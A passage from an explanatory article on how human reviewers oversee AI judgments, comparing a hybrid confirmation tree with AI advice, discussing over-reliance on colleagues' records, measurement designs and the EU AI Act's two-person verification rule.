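| Sentiment of beer reviews | 0.3 | 1.30 |

The tree did better on all ten tasks, but on four of them the interval around the gain includes zero. The pooled gain is 4.45 points (3.73 to 5.27). Lay people's rearrest predictions strongly influence that figure because they make up 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. If every dataset counts equally, the average gain is about 3.4 points.

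AI advice needs one human judgment per case, and the hybrid confirmation tree needs 200 to 490 more per 1,000 cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, found that the tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a vote among three people in six datasets, and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

#### Where the gain comes from

The two methods differ in how they settle a disagreement between a person and the AI. In about 210 of 1,000 cases, the person was wrong and the AI was right. People who received the AI's advice adopted it in 34% of these cases, whereas the second person in the tree independently sided with the AI in 71%, so the tree got about 78 more of these cases right.

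In about 130 other cases, the person was right and the AI was wrong. People who received the wrong advice rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person in the tree rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, probably because these cases were hard for people as well. The tree therefore loses about 43 right answers in these cases. It still gets more right answers overall, mainly because the AI was right 77% of the time.

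When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice. When the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate, which is a serious weakness if the point of review is to catch the AI's mistakes. At 77% AI accuracy, the tree therefore rejected about eight fewer right answers per 100 cases but accepted about 2.7 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, AI advice was the better method, even though the tree was more accurate overall.

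#### When the tree fails

If everyone's mistakes are independent, people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the formula in *Beyond AI advice* simplifies to

accuracy of the tree = *h*² + 2*a* × *h*(1 − *h*)

With people who are 70% accurate and an AI that is 75% accurate, the tree is 80.5% accurate, which beats both. With a 90% accurate AI, the tree is 86.8% accurate, so the AI would do better alone. Two people who are both wrong can outvote the AI, and once the AI is more than 84.5% accurate, reviewers this fallible overturn its correct answers more often than they fix its wrong ones. The AIs in the ten datasets were between 52% and 87% accurate, and many current systems are better than that.

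The tree also needs people who can do the task. People judging hotel reviews without help were right 51% of the time, about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. With these figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%.

In 16 more comparisons, the researchers showed people explanations of the AI's judgment or other extra information. The tree was more accurate than these people in 11, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three, all of which used hotel reviews. In one of those three, participants had been told how accurate the AI was, and they beat the tree by six points, presumably because they deferred to the AI more. Experienced clinicians diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's advice alone.

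The benefit also shrinks when people and the AI make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues show that if the two make nearly identical decisions, the tree can't beat both the AI and a three-person vote. People's mistakes usually resemble other people's more than a machine's, which is the reason to give the AI one of the three votes. But a moderation classifier trained on a team's old decisions may well have learned the team's mistakes.

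The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who the second person is. Among people in the lowest third for accuracy, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points if a high performer settled disagreements, but did one point worse than AI advice if another low performer did. A company with few senior staff should therefore have them review second. They would have to judge the case without seeing the junior person's answer, which few escalation tools allow.

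#### Using it on a live queue

The people who broke ties in the reanalysis didn't know they were doing so. In a real queue, the second person would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might become more careful or more inclined to side with the colleague.

Moderation has another obstacle, because many queues contain only posts that the AI has flagged. Hiding the "violates policy" label achieves nothing if every post in the queue has it. The team would have to mix in unflagged posts, and adding an equal number would double the first reviewer's work.

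The comparison also tests independence from the AI. The people who received AI advice saw no colleagues' verdicts, so the 4.45 points are not an estimate of what a team would gain by hiding those verdicts from its reviewers.

### Opinions on request, and reasons instead of verdicts

Second opinions on request take little extra work, but a reviewer has to suspect that she needs one. The participants who worked with film reviews asked for one only slightly more often when the AI was wrong. An over-confident reviewer won't ask, so this design works best as an addition to routine checks on a random sample.

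Showing reasons without verdicts seems more promising, because the next analyst can compare a reason with her own case. A list of checks would also show her when a colleague had made none. But some reasons reveal the verdict. If a note says that the account owner confirmed a login by phone, for example, she can be fairly sure her colleague considered the alert harmless.

Research on AI explanations is only a rough guide to how this design would work, and it isn't encouraging. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists over-reliance among the side effects of explaining an AI's output. A colleague's fluent note could have the same effect on a reviewer who doesn't check it.

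### Measuring the peer effect in a live queue

A team can measure how much its peer record influences reviewers by having the software randomly show or hide the record when a reviewer opens a case. The AI flag stays visible either way. Each reviewer should get both kinds of case, so that differences between reviewers don't distort the result.

The team then needs to know which flags were right. Experts could determine this without seeing the record or the reviewer's decision. The main results are the differences between how often reviewers uphold flags when they can see the record and when they can't, calculated separately for right and wrong flags.

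Suppose 90% of flags are right, and the team tests 1,700 flags with the record hidden and 1,700 with it visible. Each group then contains about 1,530 right flags and 170 wrong ones. These results are invented:

| | Record hidden | Record visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags upheld | 85% | 93% |
| Wrong flags upheld | 40% | 55% |
| All flags overridden | 19.5% | 10.8% |
| All decisions correct | 82.5% | 88.2% |

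The record makes reviewers more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. An audit that measured only overall accuracy would miss the second effect.

#### Why more disagreement isn't better oversight

Hiding the record in this example adds 87 overrides per 1,000 flags, but 72 of them reject correct flags and only 15 catch wrong ones. A higher override rate doesn't by itself show better scrutiny, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would override half of all flags while providing no oversight.

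The extra overrides from hiding the record are worth having here only if upholding a wrong flag does more than 4.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one (72 divided by 15). That seems unlikely when the error is a post wrongly taken down, unless the post matters a great deal, but it is quite likely when the error is an alert wrongly marked harmless.

#### How many cases it takes

With 170 wrong flags in each group, a team has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55%, but the 95% confidence interval for the rise would still run from about 4 to 26 points. The break-even ratio of 4.8 could be anywhere from about 3 to 16, so a team might learn that the record misleads reviewers without learning whether to hide it.

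Detecting a smaller effect takes far more cases. A rise from 40% to 45%, for example, requires about 1,530 wrong flags in each group, or more than 30,000 flags in total. If only 2% of flags are wrong, the original test grows from 3,400 flags to 17,000. A moderator who handles 1,500 items a day could review that many in about 11 shifts, but it is far too much work for the experts who have to determine the correct answers.

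Planting cases with known answers avoids most of that work, since 340 wrong flags are enough to detect the larger effect. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, suggests something similar in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a "forced error mode" that tests whether overseers trust a system too much. The best cases to plant are old ones whose answers have since become clear, because they come with a genuine peer record. The software must stop the reviewer's decisions on planted cases from taking effect, or the test could harm someone.

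A team should analyse records of upheld flags separately from records of overrides, because the two probably push reviewers in opposite directions and the effects could cancel out. It also has to hide every version of the record, including tallies and lists of similar cases. If the AI learned from old closures, the test still won't measure that part of colleagues' influence.

Few organisations are likely to go this far without outside pressure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive measurements of how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that two people signed, but not that the second one thought about what they were signing. Measurement is hard when nobody can establish the right answer, a problem that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises for many decisions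 under European law.

### When to leave the record visible

The most obvious drawback of independent review is that it takes more time. A moderator who handles 1,500 items in eight hours spends about 19 seconds on each. If recording a judgment before the record appears adds five seconds per item, she gets through about 1,190. If she takes this extra step for only a random tenth of her items, she gets through about 1,460, and the team still collects independent judgments continuously.

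Independent review also makes verdicts less consistent, and users whose identical posts get different verdicts will reasonably complain. Clearer rules would help more than letting reviewers copy each other, which only hides their disagreement.

Some questions have no right answer until the team picks one, such as whether a newly popular insult counts as abuse. Moderators should see the precedent in these cases, because the team wants them to follow it. If it were hidden, each moderator would apply a different rule.

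The record should also stay visible when it contains facts that the case doesn't, such as a backup schedule. If the software can separate the verdicts from these facts, hiding only the verdicts is better than hiding everything.

Novices lose the most when a team hides its past decisions. A new analyst who is right 60% of the time would be right more often if she followed a colleague who is right 90% of the time. If she is the only person who will look at a case, she should see what that colleague decided on similar ones. If her job is to check his work, copying him defeats the purpose and may teach her less. She could record her own view before seeing his view and reasons, so that she can learn from him and still judge independently.

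Hiding the record is most justified when the second reviewer's job is to catch errors, wrong acceptances do great harm, and nobody will look at the case again. A visible record is usually more sensible for a single quick decision that someone can appeal.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act bars organisations from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Remote biometric systems identify people from a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing a face on security footage with a database.

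The category is narrower than it sounds. The European Commission gives the example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out banned visitors. The system isn't remote if visitors have to step in front of the camera. The category also excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who she claims to be.

#### What "separately" may require

The Act doesn't define "separately", and its preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, allows a fairly loose reading. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The check shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

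Any plausible reading requires each person to make her own check. In the Mayfield case, Wieners at first endorsed the fingerprint match without fully examining the prints, so that endorsement wouldn't count. Massey knew his colleague's conclusion but probably made a full examination. His verification would satisfy a relaxed reading that requires only a separate check, but not a stricter one that also bars the second person from knowing the first person's verdict.

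The rule's purpose supports the stricter reading, since a second person who follows the first adds little protection against a wrong match, but the preamble supports the relaxed one because it never mentions hiding anything. In its non-binding guide, AESIA tells organisations to have a procedure that ensures separate verification, but it doesn't say whether the second person may see the first verdict. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act more generally for lacking rules on how organisations should arrange oversight.

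To be safe under both readings, an organisation can hide the first verdict until the second person has recorded hers, and log the time of each verdict and what was on each screen. Both people would still start from the same AI match, as the FBI's examiners did. Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the AI's output, but has no equivalent provision about over-relying on colleagues.

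#### Exceptions and dates

The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of remote identification, so this exemption could leave many of the cases in which a wrong match does the most harm outside the rule.

The rule does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment left the wording of Article 14(5) unchanged. The requirements for this category apply from 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

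Systems in use before that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
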